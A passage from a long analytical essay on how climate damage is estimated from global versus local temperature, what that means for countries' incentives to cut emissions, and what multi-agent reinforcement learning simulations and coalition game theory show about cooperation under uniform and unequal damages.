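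They suspect that trade explains the effect. In an ordinary year, a country with a poor harvest can buy from one with a good harvest. When the whole world is hot, more countries have poor harvests at once, and there is less to buy. Bilal and Känzig tested trade between pairs of countries and found that it accounts for little of the gap between global and local estimates. The two teams agree that models based on local weather miss a lot, but they disagree about how much of it trade explains.

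Neal and colleagues use data from 1962 to 2022, so both studies draw on much the same history of global temperature and are not independent confirmations.

### Sixty temperatures, not ten thousand

A panel of 173 countries over 60 years has about 10,000 observations, but only 60 values of global temperature. Each shock lasts a couple of years, so there are even fewer separate episodes. Adding countries does not help much, since they all experience the same global temperature in the same year.

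With so few episodes, a handful of hot years could have preceded recessions by chance. Bilal and Känzig therefore control for recessions, commodity prices and American interest rates, and they drop each year in turn to check that no single one drives the result. Leaving out the recession controls makes the estimated damage smaller, if anything. They also measure temperature over areas larger than a country but smaller than the globe, which lets them restore the year effects, and they get broadly comparable results. This test is the most persuasive because it removes world business cycles altogether. However, they acknowledge that in shorter samples of recent data the estimates are stable only with the right economic controls.

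The effect of recessions on emissions seems too small to explain the link between temperature and economic output. Bilal and Känzig calculate that ordinary yearly swings in emissions change the temperature by about 0.005 °C, compared with natural variation of about 0.1 °C.

El Niño is harder to deal with. It releases heat from the Pacific but also shifts rainfall, causing drought in some countries and floods in others. If output then falls, the shift in rainfall may explain part of the loss, and greenhouse warming need not shift rainfall in the same way. Curtin and Burgess reran the analysis in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, as part of a broader critique of estimating climate damage from historical data. In a summary of the paper, Curtin reports that the results for 1960 to 2019, on which the social cost of $1,207 depends, are sensitive to El Niño. The results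 from 1860 are more robust, but that dataset omits many of the countries most vulnerable to climate.

Bilal and Känzig report the opposite for the recent data, where their estimates stay close to the original when they control for an index of El Niño. Both sides use the same dataset, so the disagreement must come from details of how each adjusts for El Niño. Neal and colleagues also say that their results hold when they control for El Niño.

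GDP has not fully recovered ten years after a temperature shock, and the losses after that depend on the shape that Bilal and Känzig assume for the damage. Their model implies that world GDP per person would be 25% higher today if the world had not warmed since 1960, and that warming has cut growth by as much as a third this century. They think economists could have missed a loss that large because it built up in small steps that were hidden by ordinary booms and slumps.

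In *When Forecasts Meet Reality*, Emmerling, Waidelich and colleagues (2026) used five-year growth forecasts from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to look for such losses. IMF forecasters did not account for coming weather, so their forecasts can stand in for growth without new climate damage. Emmerling and colleagues adjusted these forecasts for the damage that various functions predict, including Bilal and Känzig's, and checked whether this brought the forecasts closer to actual growth between 2011 and 2019.

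The best damage functions reduced the forecast error by at most 6%, and they did so mainly because the IMF tends to be too optimistic and any predicted damage lowers its forecasts. The most severe functions predicted that the economies of several countries would shrink, but they grew. These results are evidence against very large short-run damage, but weaker evidence against a slow, steady loss, because forecasters who extrapolate from past growth have already included any effect warming had on that growth.

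### The local estimates are fragile too

The smaller, local estimates are not a safe default either. Richard Newell, Brian Prest and Steven Sexton (2021), cited by Emmerling and colleagues, show that competing models of temperature and growth are hard to tell apart by how well they predict data held back from the estimation. But when temperature affects the growth rate, the uncertainty across the best-performing models runs from an 84% loss of GDP to a 359% gain, whereas when it affects only the level of output, the losses cluster around 1% to 3%.

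One reason for the instability, according to *Climate determinism reborn* (2025), is that the regressions relate growth rates, which fluctuate around a fairly steady average, to temperatures, which keep rising. This mismatch makes the estimates sensitive to small changes in the equation. For example, adding more past years can change the estimated effect from permanent to temporary.

Individual events can also affect the estimates. Curtin reports that removing six observations out of more than 6,000 shrinks the effect that Burke and colleagues found by about a quarter. These observations include Rwanda, where the genocide happened in a hot year, and Armenia, where the economy collapsed with the Soviet Union in a cold year. Because the same curve applies to every country, both events affect the predicted effect of heat on the United States.

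The estimated loss also depends on the time span over which changes are measured. *The Effects of Climate and Weather on Economic Output* (2025) uses data for regions within countries. Using yearly changes, it projects that 2 °C of warming would reduce GDP per person in 2100 by about 35%. The world loss is statistically insignificant when it uses changes over longer periods, although the hottest regions still suffer losses.

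Estimates of climate damage can depend heavily on one country's data. *The economic commitment of climate change*, by Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz (*Nature*, April 2024), estimated that climate change would reduce world income by 19% within 26 years, or $38 trillion a year by 2049. According to Retraction Watch (2025), critics found anomalies in the data for Uzbekistan. Excluding that country brought the paper's projected loss of 62% by 2100 into line with earlier studies, which had found about a third as much. Another critic, Christof Schötz, argued that the paper treated regions as more independent than they are, and that the results were not statistically significant after correcting for this.

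The authors retracted the paper in December 2025. According to the journal's notice, quoted by Retraction Watch, the changes were "too substantial for a correction". In a new analysis posted that August, the authors estimated a loss of 17% instead of 19%, with a wider range of uncertainty. They changed their method as well as their data, so the similar figures do not show that the error was harmless. Schötz thinks the new version still ignores correlations between distant regions in the same economic zone.

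*Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), a statement from the authors' institute, PIK in Potsdam, reports that in the revised analysis damage by mid-century still exceeds the cost of cutting emissions, with the heaviest losses in poor regions. Neal and colleagues used the form of the Kotz model but estimated it with their own national data, so the faulty Uzbek figures do not explain their results.

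Global estimates rely on too few temperature observations, and local estimates depend too heavily on the choice of equation. The usual figure of 1% to 3% of GDP per degree is probably too low because it excludes any harm common to all countries, but the evidence for 20% or more still seems limited.

### Which countries lose

The choice of temperature also changes which countries have a reason to act. In 2018, Katharine Ricke and colleagues published the best-known estimates of the social cost of carbon by country, based largely on the local-temperature curve from Burke and colleagues. Their median estimate of the global cost was $417 per tonne of CO2, of which India bore $86, the United States $48 and China $24. Cold countries such as Russia and Canada had negative costs, meaning another tonne would benefit them.

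Bilal and Känzig find losses in almost every region when the global temperature rises. A 1 °C shock lowers GDP by close to 20% at its worst in Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, and by nearly 10% in Europe and North America. These losses are more even than those in Ricke's study, but hot regions still lose about twice as much. The regional estimates are imprecise. *Climate determinism reborn* cites a 2024 study by Berg, Curtis and Mark that separates global from national temperature and finds rich countries more vulnerable.

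### When a country's own losses justify its own cuts

Bilal and Känzig (2025), in *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?*, calculate how far the United States and the European Union should cut emissions if each counts only its own losses, treating the EU as a single decision-maker:

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic cost of carbon, global temperature | $226 | $216 |
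| Domestic cost of carbon, local temperature | $22 | $28 |
| Share of economy worth decarbonising, global temperature | 86% | 84% |
| Share of economy worth decarbonising, local temperature | 30% | 32% |

About 23% would be worth decarbonising even if warming did no harm, because some clean power and transport already costs no more than the alternative. The large domestic costs justify most of the remaining steps, except very expensive ones such as removing carbon dioxide from the air at more than $240 a tonne.

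The result depends on abatement costs as well as damages. Bilal and Känzig use an American cost curve for both economies. Abatement costs are higher in DICE-2023, where eliminating the last tonne of emissions costs $515 in 2050. With that curve, a carbon price of $226 would cut emissions by about 60%, and a price of $22 by about 14%. Acting alone would still cut emissions much more under the larger damages, but by well under 86%.

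Whether cutting emissions is in the United States' own interest also depends on where the true social cost of carbon lies within a wide confidence interval. The country bears about a sixth of the global harm in the paper's calculation. At the lower end of the interval, the social cost is $399 a tonne, so the domestic cost would be about $66. That is less than the $80 a tonne that emissions cuts cost on average in the research the paper cites.

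A government could value emissions cuts more highly without being convinced that Bilal and Känzig are right. If it gave their estimate a 25% chance of being correct and the local estimate 75%, it would value an avoided tonne at 0.25 × $226 + 0.75 × $22 = $73, more than three times the local estimate.

A country's incentive to cut emissions depends as much on its size as on the damage per tonne. A cut costing $80 a tonne pays for itself only if the country bears at least 6.6% of the global harm when the social cost of carbon is $1,207 a tonne, or 54% when it is $149. Under uniform damages, a country's share of the harm is roughly its share of world output, so only a few economies are large enough to reach 6.6%, and none reaches 54%.

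Uniformity is not what produces these cuts. The following table assumes that every region loses the same percentage of output, and uses the abatement costs in DICE-2023 for 2050:

| Emissions cut by | Social cost of $149 | Social cost of $1,207 |
|---|---|---|
| One of 27 equal regions, acting alone | 6% | 22% |
| A region with a quarter of world output, acting alone | 19% | 72% |
| Any region under full cooperation | 46% | 100% |

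Damages are uniform throughout the table, but self-interested emissions cuts range from 6% to 72% because they increase with the size of the damage and the size of the region.

Larger damages do not remove the incentive to free-ride. For one of 27 equal regions, the gap between acting alone and full cooperation grows from 40 percentage points to 78. Even for the large region, it stays at about 28 points. The gap closes only when a region's own losses exceed the cost of avoiding its last tonne of emissions, which here would require the region to have 43% of world output. Bilal and Känzig accept that smaller economies may not find it worthwhile to decarbonise alone and that international coordination still has a role.

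Their calculation also holds other countries' emissions fixed. If American cuts made oil cheaper and other countries burned more of it, each dollar the United States spent on cuts would prevent less warming, so its self-interest would justify smaller cuts.

### What would settle the dispute

More years of data will help answer this question, but slowly, because each year adds only one observation of global temperature. Bilal and Känzig's data end in 2019, before the exceptional heat of 2023. By their estimate, a 0.2 °C shock should leave world output nearly 3% lower after six years than it would otherwise have been. Economists could record that prediction and their intended controls now, then check it around 2030. One episode would not settle the question, because a war or financial crisis could easily change output by as much.

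A better test would estimate the effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and other causes separately. If 0.1 °C does the same economic harm whatever causes it, global temperature is probably a sound measure. If only El Niño years show large losses, the estimate is weak evidence about greenhouse warming. Volcanic eruptions are especially useful because economic events cannot cause them, though large ones are rare.

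Economists could also test a scale between local and global by relating output to the temperature of nearby seas and neighbouring countries, while keeping the year effects. To test the trade explanation, they could check whether countries that import much of their food lose more in globally hot years than countries that grow their own. Better regional accounts from hot, poor countries would help with both tests, since *The Effects of Climate and Weather on Economic Output* shows that gaps in the data used by Kalkuhl and Wenz affected their results.

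Researchers could test the competing methods on simulated economies. They would take the weather from a climate model, add a known amount of damage and a realistic number of recessions, and apply each method to 60 years of the resulting data. If the global method often found a loss of 20% per degree when the true loss was 3%, its real-world results would deserve little weight. The same would be true of the estimates behind most current carbon prices if the local method found 3% when the true loss was 20%.

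## What made simulated regions cooperate when damages were uniform?

Marjou and colleagues ran RICE-N with its 27 default regions in two ways. In one test the regions could not negotiate, and in the other they used the model's default bilateral bargaining. For each test, Marjou and colleagues trained the regions from scratch five times. Each training lasted 40,000 episodes, and an episode is one simulated century. These are the averages:

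| | No negotiation | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Warming at the end of the century | 5.8 °C | 3.0 °C |
| Total reward of all regions | 165.5 | 152.9 |

Results varied little between training runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.3 °C and 3.4 points of reward, so chance is unlikely to explain either gap.

Uniform damages alone cannot explain the gaps between the two tests, because every region faced the same damage curve in both. Without negotiation, nothing bound the self-interested regions, and equal losses were not enough to stop them from letting the world warm by 5.8 °C. Negotiation explains the gaps, although it may have worked better because damages were uniform.

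### Less warming but lower rewards

Total reward fell by 7.6% when the regions negotiated. Of the 27 regions, 25 lost and two broke even, and the largest loss was 27%. When Marjou and colleagues varied the regions' population and technology settings, negotiation lowered rewards in every case.

Negotiation reduced the RICE-N regions' total welfare, and so left them further from full cooperation, even though the world warmed much less. An agreement that serves its members should raise their total welfare, as full cooperation does in the four-region example. Marjou and colleagues could not explain why negotiation reduced it.

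Abatement may not account for all of the lost reward. In the paper's table, the average saving rate rose more than fivefold under negotiation, though the paper's text describes it as lower. Saving more reduces consumption, and reward comes from consumption. The regions also almost entirely stopped exporting. To measure how much reward was lost to abatement alone, a modeller would have to hold saving and trade fixed.

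Renting, Wozny and colleagues (2023) entered the competition built on RICE-N and critiqued the model in *AI4GCC*. They made all the regions behave identically for a century and tried every combination of five kinds of action at ten levels each, which took 100,000 runs. Only the mitigation rate and the saving rate affected the climate and economic scores. The combination with the highest reward did poorly on both scores.

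Since every region acted alike in these runs, the highest-reward combination is roughly what the regions would choose if they had to share one policy. That combination still left the climate score low, so RICE-N regions seem to have little to gain from strong joint abatement, at least within a century. This fits the fall in total reward that Marjou and colleagues found. Renting and colleagues tried only constant policies, and one that started gently and tightened later might have done better.

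### How action masks raise abatement

Renting and colleagues think the negotiating rules, rather than a learned willingness to cooperate, explain the high mitigation rates. Under bilateral bargaining, an action mask holds each region to the highest rate it has accepted. With 27 regions sending and receiving proposals, the researchers count 54 in each round, and one of them is likely to contain a high rate.

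A rough calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose an untrained network picks each proposed rate at random from ten levels, and regions accept half of all proposals. Any one proposal then has a 5% chance of both containing the highest rate and winning acceptance. The chance that at least one of the 54 does so is

> 1 − 0.95^54 = 94%

A region that behaves at random would almost always end up with the strictest commitment available, without wanting it or knowing what it does.

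The strongest evidence is that the protocol performed better after one episode of training than after long training. A network has learned almost nothing after one episode, so results should have improved with more training if the regions were discovering the benefits of cooperation. They got worse, which suggests that the regions were learning to escape commitments. Renting and colleagues entered three nearly untrained versions in the part of the competition that scored only results, though they admitted that this was against the competition's spirit.

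Long training does not remove the effect, however. Warming in the tests by Marjou and colleagues was still only 3.0 °C after 40,000 episodes, and they saw no significant difference between 10,000 and 40,000. The same arithmetic may explain why, since a region avoids a high commitment only if it makes no high deal in the round. If training cut from 5% to 2% the chance that any one proposal is both high and accepted, the region would still end up with a high commitment about two times in three.

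Masks would also explain why the regions accepted lower rewards. A region cannot back out of a deal that lowers its reward once it has signed, so its abatement is no longer evidence of what it would prefer. Renting and colleagues object that nobody can force a real state to keep its promises this way. They would prefer that other regions make free-riding unattractive.

### Why the regions could not punish each other

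In RICE-N, regions can punish a free-rider by putting tariffs on its goods or buying less from it. Renting and colleagues tested both methods.

For the tariff test, the regions first trained for 100,000 episodes without negotiation. Some were then chosen at random as targets, and all the others charged them a high tariff, charged them none, or behaved as they had learned to. After 1,000 runs of each condition, the targets' rewards did not differ significantly. Tariffs also left the targets' rewards unchanged in a further test with heavy trade, where they should hurt most. The regions that imposed the tariffs lost between 0.02% and 6.5% of their own rewards.

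The cause is how the model counts consumption. A tariff reduces the importing region's consumption of foreign goods. The exporter still gives up the goods it produced for sale, and its own consumption stays the same. Buying less from a region helps that region instead of penalizing it. When Renting and colleagues stopped all trade, every region's reward rose, by amounts ranging from 1% to more than twentyfold, because consumers in the model prefer domestic goods and imports do not make up for what a region exports.

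The regions therefore have no effective punishment except abating less themselves. Renting and colleagues conclude that any apparent skill at negotiation probably comes from random behaviour, favourable masks or both. This conclusion may be slightly too strong, since a threat to stop abating can in principle support an agreement, but no one has shown that the regions in these experiments use such a threat.

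### Larger losses over a longer horizon

In RICE-N, warming reduces output by about 8.5% if no region abates. The simulation stops after a century, so it leaves out the later harm from the regions' emissions. Renting and colleagues suspected that climate damage was too small and too distant to influence the regions' behaviour. They extended the simulation to 200 and then 300 years, which raised the losses to about 13% and 22%, but mitigation rates did not change when they retrained the regions without a negotiating protocol.

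Free-riding could produce exactly this result. Suppose that warming is proportional to total emissions, that damage grows with the square of warming, and that all 27 regions emit equally. A region that stopped emitting altogether, while the rest carried on, would reduce warming by 1/27. Its own eventual loss would fall from 22% of output to

> 22% × (26/27)² = 20.4%

A region would pay for abatement from the start to save 1.6% of output in the distant future, and discounting makes that benefit even smaller. Because every region faces the same percentage loss, this gives none of them much reason to prevent it.

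Another possible explanation is that the regions missed some abatement that would have benefited them, because learning agents have more trouble connecting an early decision with its late consequences in a longer simulation. The runs also had no negotiation protocol, so they show only that larger uniform damages did not produce abatement without one. Regions that could negotiate might have responded to the higher stakes.

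A fixed end date weakens cooperation in another way. In the repeated version of the four-region example, the threat of losing future cooperation deters a region from defecting. That threat is absent in the last round, so every region abates only 1 unit. Defecting in the second-to-last round therefore brings no later penalty, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Extending the simulation from 100 to 300 years still leaves a last round, so the problem remains.

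### Climate clubs with and without a way out

Wozny, Renting and colleagues (2023), in *AI4GCC*, also designed the Basic Club protocol, which they modelled on Nordhaus's climate clubs and the European Union's carbon border tariff. Regions that commit to the same mitigation level form a club, so several clubs can exist at once. A club at level 9 must charge a tariff of at least 3 on goods from a region at level 7, and at least 5 on goods from a region at level 5. The rules also cap tariffs on regions that abate at least as much as the club.

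Wozny and colleagues compared this protocol with a version in which a region could choose to defect, which freed it from its club's mitigation level:

| Rules | Warming over 100 years |
|---|---|
| No protocol | 4.43 °C |
| Basic Club with defection allowed | 3.20 °C |
| Basic Club | 2.09 °C |

When regions could leave the club, its effect on warming fell by nearly half. Damages were the same in all three cases, so that part of the effect depended on regions being unable to leave.

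The other half may not be better evidence of voluntary cooperation. If regions tossed a coin each time to decide whether to defect, warming should end up near 3.26 °C, the midpoint between 4.43 °C and 2.09 °C. The actual result was 3.20 °C. This does not prove that the regions chose at random, but their average behaviour gives no sign that they had learned to value the club. Tariffs probably did not keep them in it, because tariffs did not reduce the target's reward. Wozny and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and say that modellers should fix it before testing how robust the clubs are.

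Abatement costs still differed between regions when damages were equal. In 40 runs of the version with defection, a region's abatement costs were strongly correlated with its carbon intensity (0.94), as the model's cost equation would suggest. Regions with less advanced technology also tended to pay more.

The 2025 version of RICE-N, published by the International Conference on Machine Learning, compares two protocols, Bilateral Negotiation and Basic Club, with a baseline without negotiation. Both protocols significantly reduce warming, slightly reduce production, and spread the cost of cutting emissions more equitably.

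Zhang and colleagues credit the negotiating methods for these results. The comparison supports this, because it varies the rules of negotiation and not the distribution of climate damage. It therefore cannot show that equal losses cause cooperation. Lower warming alone also does not show that regions would keep their promises if they were free to break them.

### Four identical regions without masks

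In the original RICE-N that Zhang and colleagues introduced, all the regions share one neural network, which could also affect cooperation. If the network learns that one region profits by rejecting a deal, it may start rejecting similar deals for every region. It has little opportunity to learn how a region fares when it alone free-rides. Sharing a network might make the regions behave more alike than independent governments would, although none of these experiments isolates the effect.

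Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, gave each of four regions its own network and used no binding masks. The regions had identical costs and damages, the most favourable conditions for the argument that equal losses make bargaining easy.

They adapted a model from Lassen, Agriesti and colleagues (2025), in *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Each year, the model's regions decide how much effort to put into clean energy, methane cuts and better land use. Regions can also spend money to protect themselves from climate damage, the selfish option that Marjou and colleagues wanted to see in RICE-N. Damage rises with the fourth power of warming, so doubling the warming multiplies the damage by 16.

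To calculate warming, Lassen and colleagues trained a neural network on 20,000 emission paths to imitate CICERO-SCM, a climate model that tracks 40 gases and other pollutants. Using the network made each step of training the simulated regions more than 100 times faster, and in a test with four identical regions it led to the same policies as the original model.

The regions in this earlier model cannot negotiate. Lassen and colleagues were testing their climate component, not cooperation. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues report that regions trained in this environment invested less in abatement than they would have under a simple coordinated plan.

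Moll-Elsborg and colleagues extended the simulation to the 70 years from 2016 to 2085 and added negotiation. Each year, every region tells each of the others how much methane abatement it promises and how much it requests in return. Each region accepts or rejects the offers it receives, and then all the regions act. In the first set of experiments, breaking a promise had no consequences.

They compared what the regions learned with two policies that they wrote themselves. Under *equal effort*, all four regions take the same actions every year. Under *unilateral deviation*, one region abates less while the other three continue as before. Rewards are negative because they count only costs, so a number closer to zero is better:

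| Damage level | Total reward, learned policies | Total reward, equal effort | Total reward, one defector | Defector's gain | Loss to each other region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −50.15 to −50.12 | −49.60 | −49.62 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Medium | −89.50 to −88.15 | −87.12 | −87.32 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| High | −210.33 to −206.01 | −190.83 | −191.76 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

A lone defector gains at every damage level, while the other three regions and the group as a whole lose. The gain is at most about 1% of the region's costs, but that is enough to make equal effort unstable if nobody retaliates. This is the same free-rider problem as in the four-region example, but this model adds a delayed climate response and several ways to abate.

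The learned policies did worse than equal effort every time. They also divided the abatement very unevenly, although the regions were identical. Regions' shares ranged from 1% to 59% at low damages and from 12% to 44% at high damages.

More equal effort did not bring the regions closer to the coordinated result. Their total reward fell short of the equal-effort benchmark by about 1% at low damages, 1% to 3% at medium damages, and 8% to 10% at high damages. At the medium and high levels, every region in every run was worse off than it would have been under equal effort. Raising every region's losses by the same amount therefore increased the potential gains from cooperation but did not make the regions cooperate.

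These regions also had good opportunities to reward and punish each other. They could see one another's emissions and promises, and they valued next year's reward at 99.9% of this year's. In the repeated four-region example, full cooperation requires only that regions value the next round half as much as the present one. Mutual restraint still did not emerge among the simulated regions. The fixed end date could be one reason, and agents that learn by trial and error may also have trouble discovering the strategy of cooperating only as long as others do.

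The experiment is small, with three training runs per result, and the defection test holds the other regions' behaviour fixed. Equal effort is a useful benchmark rather than the best possible policy. Even so, the experiment is the cleanest test of whether equal damages are sufficient for cooperation, because the regions are identical and no masks enforce their commitments.

### What changed when broken promises had a cost

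Moll-Elsborg and colleagues then introduced a fine for any region whose methane abatement fell below its highest accepted commitment. The regions remained free to break their promises if they paid. Damages stayed at the medium level, so the results differ only because of the fine:

| Fine | Total reward before fines | Peak warming | Average commitment accepted by a region |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −89.50 to −88.15 | 1.54 to 1.56 °C | – |
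| Low | −85.86 to −85.10 | 1.47 to 1.48 °C | 0.11 to 0.68 |
| Medium | −85.57 to −85.25 | 1.47 °C | 0.19 to 0.83 |
| High | −88.53 to −85.71 | 1.47 to 1.48 °C | 0 to 0.32 |

Commitments run from 0 for no effort to 1 for full effort. With a low fine, the regions broke 5 to 15 of 69 commitments, but total reward improved by 2.3 to 4.4 points, to above the equal-effort benchmark of −87.12. A medium fine ended the violations and left rewards about the same.

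This agreement made the group better off, unlike the negotiated outcome that Marjou and colleagues found in RICE-N, so it is much better evidence of useful cooperation. It also shows that enforcement can matter a great deal even when the regions have identical interests.

With a high fine, regions avoided ambitious promises, presumably because breaking them would be expensive. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues describe a trade-off between enforcement and participation. Their figures on commitments support this, but peak warming hardly changed. Regions promised less than under the medium fine but abated about as much. In the worst run they also paid more in total, so some of their spending on abatement or protection must have been poorly timed or divided. The high fine seems to have harmed the quality of cooperation more than it reduced abatement.

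The differences in warming are less than a tenth of a degree, partly because the model limits how quickly regions can change their emissions. These small differences still affect rewards because damage rises steeply with temperature. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues present the work as a way to compare agreements, not to predict what real countries would do.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies changes the distribution of damages and nothing else. In RICE-N, the necessary comparison has four parts, and Marjou and colleagues supplied two:

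| | No negotiation | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform damages | 5.8 °C | 3.0 °C |
| Regional damages | Not run | Not run |

Negotiation reduced warming by 2.8 °C when damages were uniform. If it reduced warming by the same amount under regional damages, uniformity would have made no difference. If it reduced warming by only 1 °C, uniform damages would have helped the regions cooperate, even though the regions did not cooperate without negotiation. A modeller needs the warming with and without negotiation under both types of damages, because regional damages could also change how much the regions abate when they do not negotiate.

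The total loss to the world should stay the same at each temperature, so that a change in the amount of damage isn't mistaken for an effect of its distribution. In the four-region example, a modeller could replace the benefit of 1 per unit of abatement in every region with benefits of 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6. Total abatement would still be 4 units in the self-interested outcome and 16 under full cooperation. If learned abatement then changed, the regions must have bargained or learned differently.

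These two reference points may change in a full climate model, so the modeller should calculate them for each damage function. The best measure of cooperation is then the share of the distance between them that the regions cover, because the amount of warming also depends on what regions would do out of self-interest.

The negotiating protocol, masks, number of years and amount of training should stay fixed across all four parts. Repeating the whole comparison with nearly untrained networks would show how much of the abatement comes from random deals and masks. Repeating it with fines instead of masks would show whether regions keep agreements they are free to break. The modeller could also freeze the behaviour of all regions but one and retrain that region to see whether it can gain by abating less.

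This could be done with existing models. The damage function in the Salesforce and Mila code already takes its coefficients as inputs, so giving it a different set for each region should be a small change. The model from Lassen and colleagues already has a separate damage coefficient for each region. Computing time is not much of an obstacle, since Marjou and colleagues ran their experiments on a single graphics card and got much the same results with a quarter of the training.

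## What happens to cooperation when damages differ between regions?

Changing the benefits in the four-region example gives a first idea of what the missing experiment might find. Suppose a unit of abatement is worth 2.5 to a vulnerable region, 1 to each of two middle regions, and −0.5 to a cold region that gains from warming. The evidence that cold countries gain is weak, so this is a harsh test. The four benefits still add up to 4, and each region's abatement cost is still half the square of its own abatement.

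Acting alone, the vulnerable region abates 2.5 units, the middle regions 1 each and the cold region none. That makes 4.5 units, compared with 4 when damages were equal. Under full cooperation each region still abates 4 units, because that level depends only on the sum of the benefits, and the combined payoff is still 32. The regions now share it very unevenly:

| | Vulnerable region | Each middle region | Cold region |
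|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit per unit of abatement | 2.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Payoff in the self-interested outcome | 8.1 | 4 | −2.25 |
| Payoff under full cooperation | 32 | 8 | −16 |
| Abatement it would choose for every region | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Gain from breaking the agreement | 1.1 | 4.5 | 10 |

If damages were equal, all four regions would choose 4 units of abatement each, but when damages differ, their choices range from 0 to 10. The cold region would refuse to sign because full cooperation leaves it 13.75 worse off than no agreement. Excusing it from abatement would not be enough. If only the other three abated 4 units each, it would still end up at −6 because the resulting cooling would harm it.

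The other regions, however, gain enough from cooperation to compensate the cold region. Cooperation raises the combined payoff by 18.1, almost exactly as much as with equal damages. The vulnerable region could give the cold region 13.75 and still be 10.1 better off than without an agreement.

The last row of the table shows what each region gains by free-riding, which means returning to its self-interested level of abatement while the others keep their promises. With equal damages, every region gained 4.5, so the temptation to free-ride already existed. With unequal damages, the vulnerable region gains only 1.1, because it suffers most when total abatement falls, while the cold region gains 10. Unequal damages therefore end the regions' unanimity and shift the temptation toward the cold region.

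### When differences enlarge a coalition

Three of the four regions could form a stable coalition when damages were equal, but with these unequal damages and no transfers, no coalition is stable if any region is free to join. The two middle regions would cooperate with each other, for a payoff of 4.5 each, but the vulnerable region would then want to join them. The three members would take its losses into account too and abate 4.5 units each, which would reduce each middle region's payoff to 3.4. One of the middle regions would then leave, because it could get 7.5 outside. Every other coalition also has a member that would do better by leaving.

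Most economists who studied agreements between countries long expected that, without transfers, unlike countries would form smaller coalitions than identical ones. Finus and McGinty (2019), in *The anti-paradox of cooperation*, call this a "coalition folk theorem". Coalition members maximise their combined payoff, which can leave some of them with too little to make staying worthwhile.

Transfers can reverse the result. McGinty (2007), in *International environmental agreements among asymmetric nations*, gives the condition: a coalition can be stable if its members' combined payoff exceeds the sum of what each would get by leaving alone. The coalition can then give every member its leaving payoff and still have something left to divide. Applied to all four regions, the condition gives:

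| | Equal damages | Unequal damages |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable region, if it leaves | 9.5 | 14.4 |
| Each middle region, if it leaves | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Cold region, if it leaves | 9.5 | −6.75 |
| Sum of the four leaving payoffs | 38 | 26.6 |
| Combined payoff if all four stay | 32 | 32 |

Full cooperation among four identical regions is unstable because they would need 38 to stay together and have only 32. The four regions with different damages need 26.6, so full cooperation becomes stable, with 5.4 left over.

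If the vulnerable region leaves, the other three stop counting its large losses and cut their abatement from 4 units each to 1.5. When one of four identical regions leaves, the rest cut back only to 3. A region that suffers most of the damage therefore has a strong reason to stay and to pay others to stay with it. The cold region's threat to leave is also weak, because the others would abate even more without it.

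Full cooperation can be stable with transfers even if no region gains from warming. If the benefits are 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the payoffs from leaving add up to 30.5, less than the 32 that full cooperation produces. But mild inequality is not enough: with benefits of 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, the payoffs from leaving add up to 36, more than 32.

Finus and McGinty prove that when regions differ in both the benefits and costs of abatement, transfers make full cooperation stable for many combinations of the two, sometimes with very large gains. Highly skewed combinations help most. Full cooperation can even be stable without transfers if the regions that benefit most from abatement also have the lowest costs, because those regions then do most of the abatement and receive most of the benefits, and don't need to pay others to cooperate.

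Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018), in *International Environmental Agreements*, are less hopeful. In their model, transfers also enlarge the coalition, but the new members all come from the group that suffers less from emissions. Total emissions barely fall, so welfare barely improves. The two results may differ because the models allow different ranges of countries. In an earlier draft, Finus and McGinty (2015) argue that models with only two or four types of country miss some of the distributions that make large coalitions possible.

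The same draft describes another way to keep unlike countries in an agreement. Members can each propose a uniform emissions cut and adopt the median or smallest proposal, rather than maximise their combined payoff. Fewer members are tempted to leave when the target is modest, and a uniform cut can spread the gains more evenly than dividing the cuts to minimise total cost. Adopting the smallest proposal fails if one member gains from warming, as the cold region in the example does, because that member would propose zero.

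A region can sign, collect its transfer and then abate less than it promised, so an agreement based on transfers also needs a way to monitor its members' abatement.

### Sharing the gains in proportion to damage

Chander and Tulkens proposed a rule for transfers in the 1990s that takes no account of leaving payoffs:

> payoff after transfers = payoff without an agreement + share of world marginal damage × total gain from cooperation

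If four regions have benefits of 2.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the total gain from cooperation is 19.5. The most vulnerable region, with the benefit of 2.5, suffers 62.5% of the marginal damage, which is the extra loss from a little more warming. It therefore receives 62.5% of the gain, and its payoff rises from 6.9 to 19.1. The payoff of each other region rises from 1.9 to 4.3.

Whether the others would stay depends on what happens when one leaves. Chander and Tulkens assume that cooperation then collapses, so a region that leaves gets 1.9 instead of the 4.3 it gets under the rule. An agreement is in the *core* if, on this assumption, no region or group of regions could do better by leaving. But if the remaining three regions kept cooperating, the one that left would get 5.4 and be better off.

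A better division exists in this case. The vulnerable region could pay the others enough to give them 5.4 each and still keep 15.9, more than the 14.4 it would get by leaving. *Asymmetry, optimal transfers and international environmental agreements* reports that, in a numerical exercise, the Chander–Tulkens rule and two other conventional rules fail in a similar way, but transfers based on what each member would get by leaving improve participation.

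Eyckmans and Tulkens (1999), in *Simulating with RICE Coalitionally Stable Burden Sharing Agreements*, tested the rule in a climate model. Chander and Tulkens's approach has a mathematical proof behind it only when damages rise in a straight line with the stock of pollution, which they do not in RICE. Eyckmans and Tulkens took the 1996 version of the model with six regions and removed trade. They also halved the discount rate to 1.5% and made damages rise with the cube of warming. These are the gains over the self-interested outcome, in billions of 1990 dollars at present value:

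| Region | Damage coefficient (US = 1) | Gain without transfers | Transfer received | Gain with transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.0 | −14 | 248 | 234 |
| Japan | 1.1 | 114 | 14 | 128 |
| European Union | 1.1 | 276 | 57 | 333 |
| China | 1.4 | −934 | 1,304 | 370 |
| Former Soviet Union | 0.8 | −340 | 412 | 72 |
| Rest of the world | 1.9 | 5,096 | −2,035 | 3,061 |

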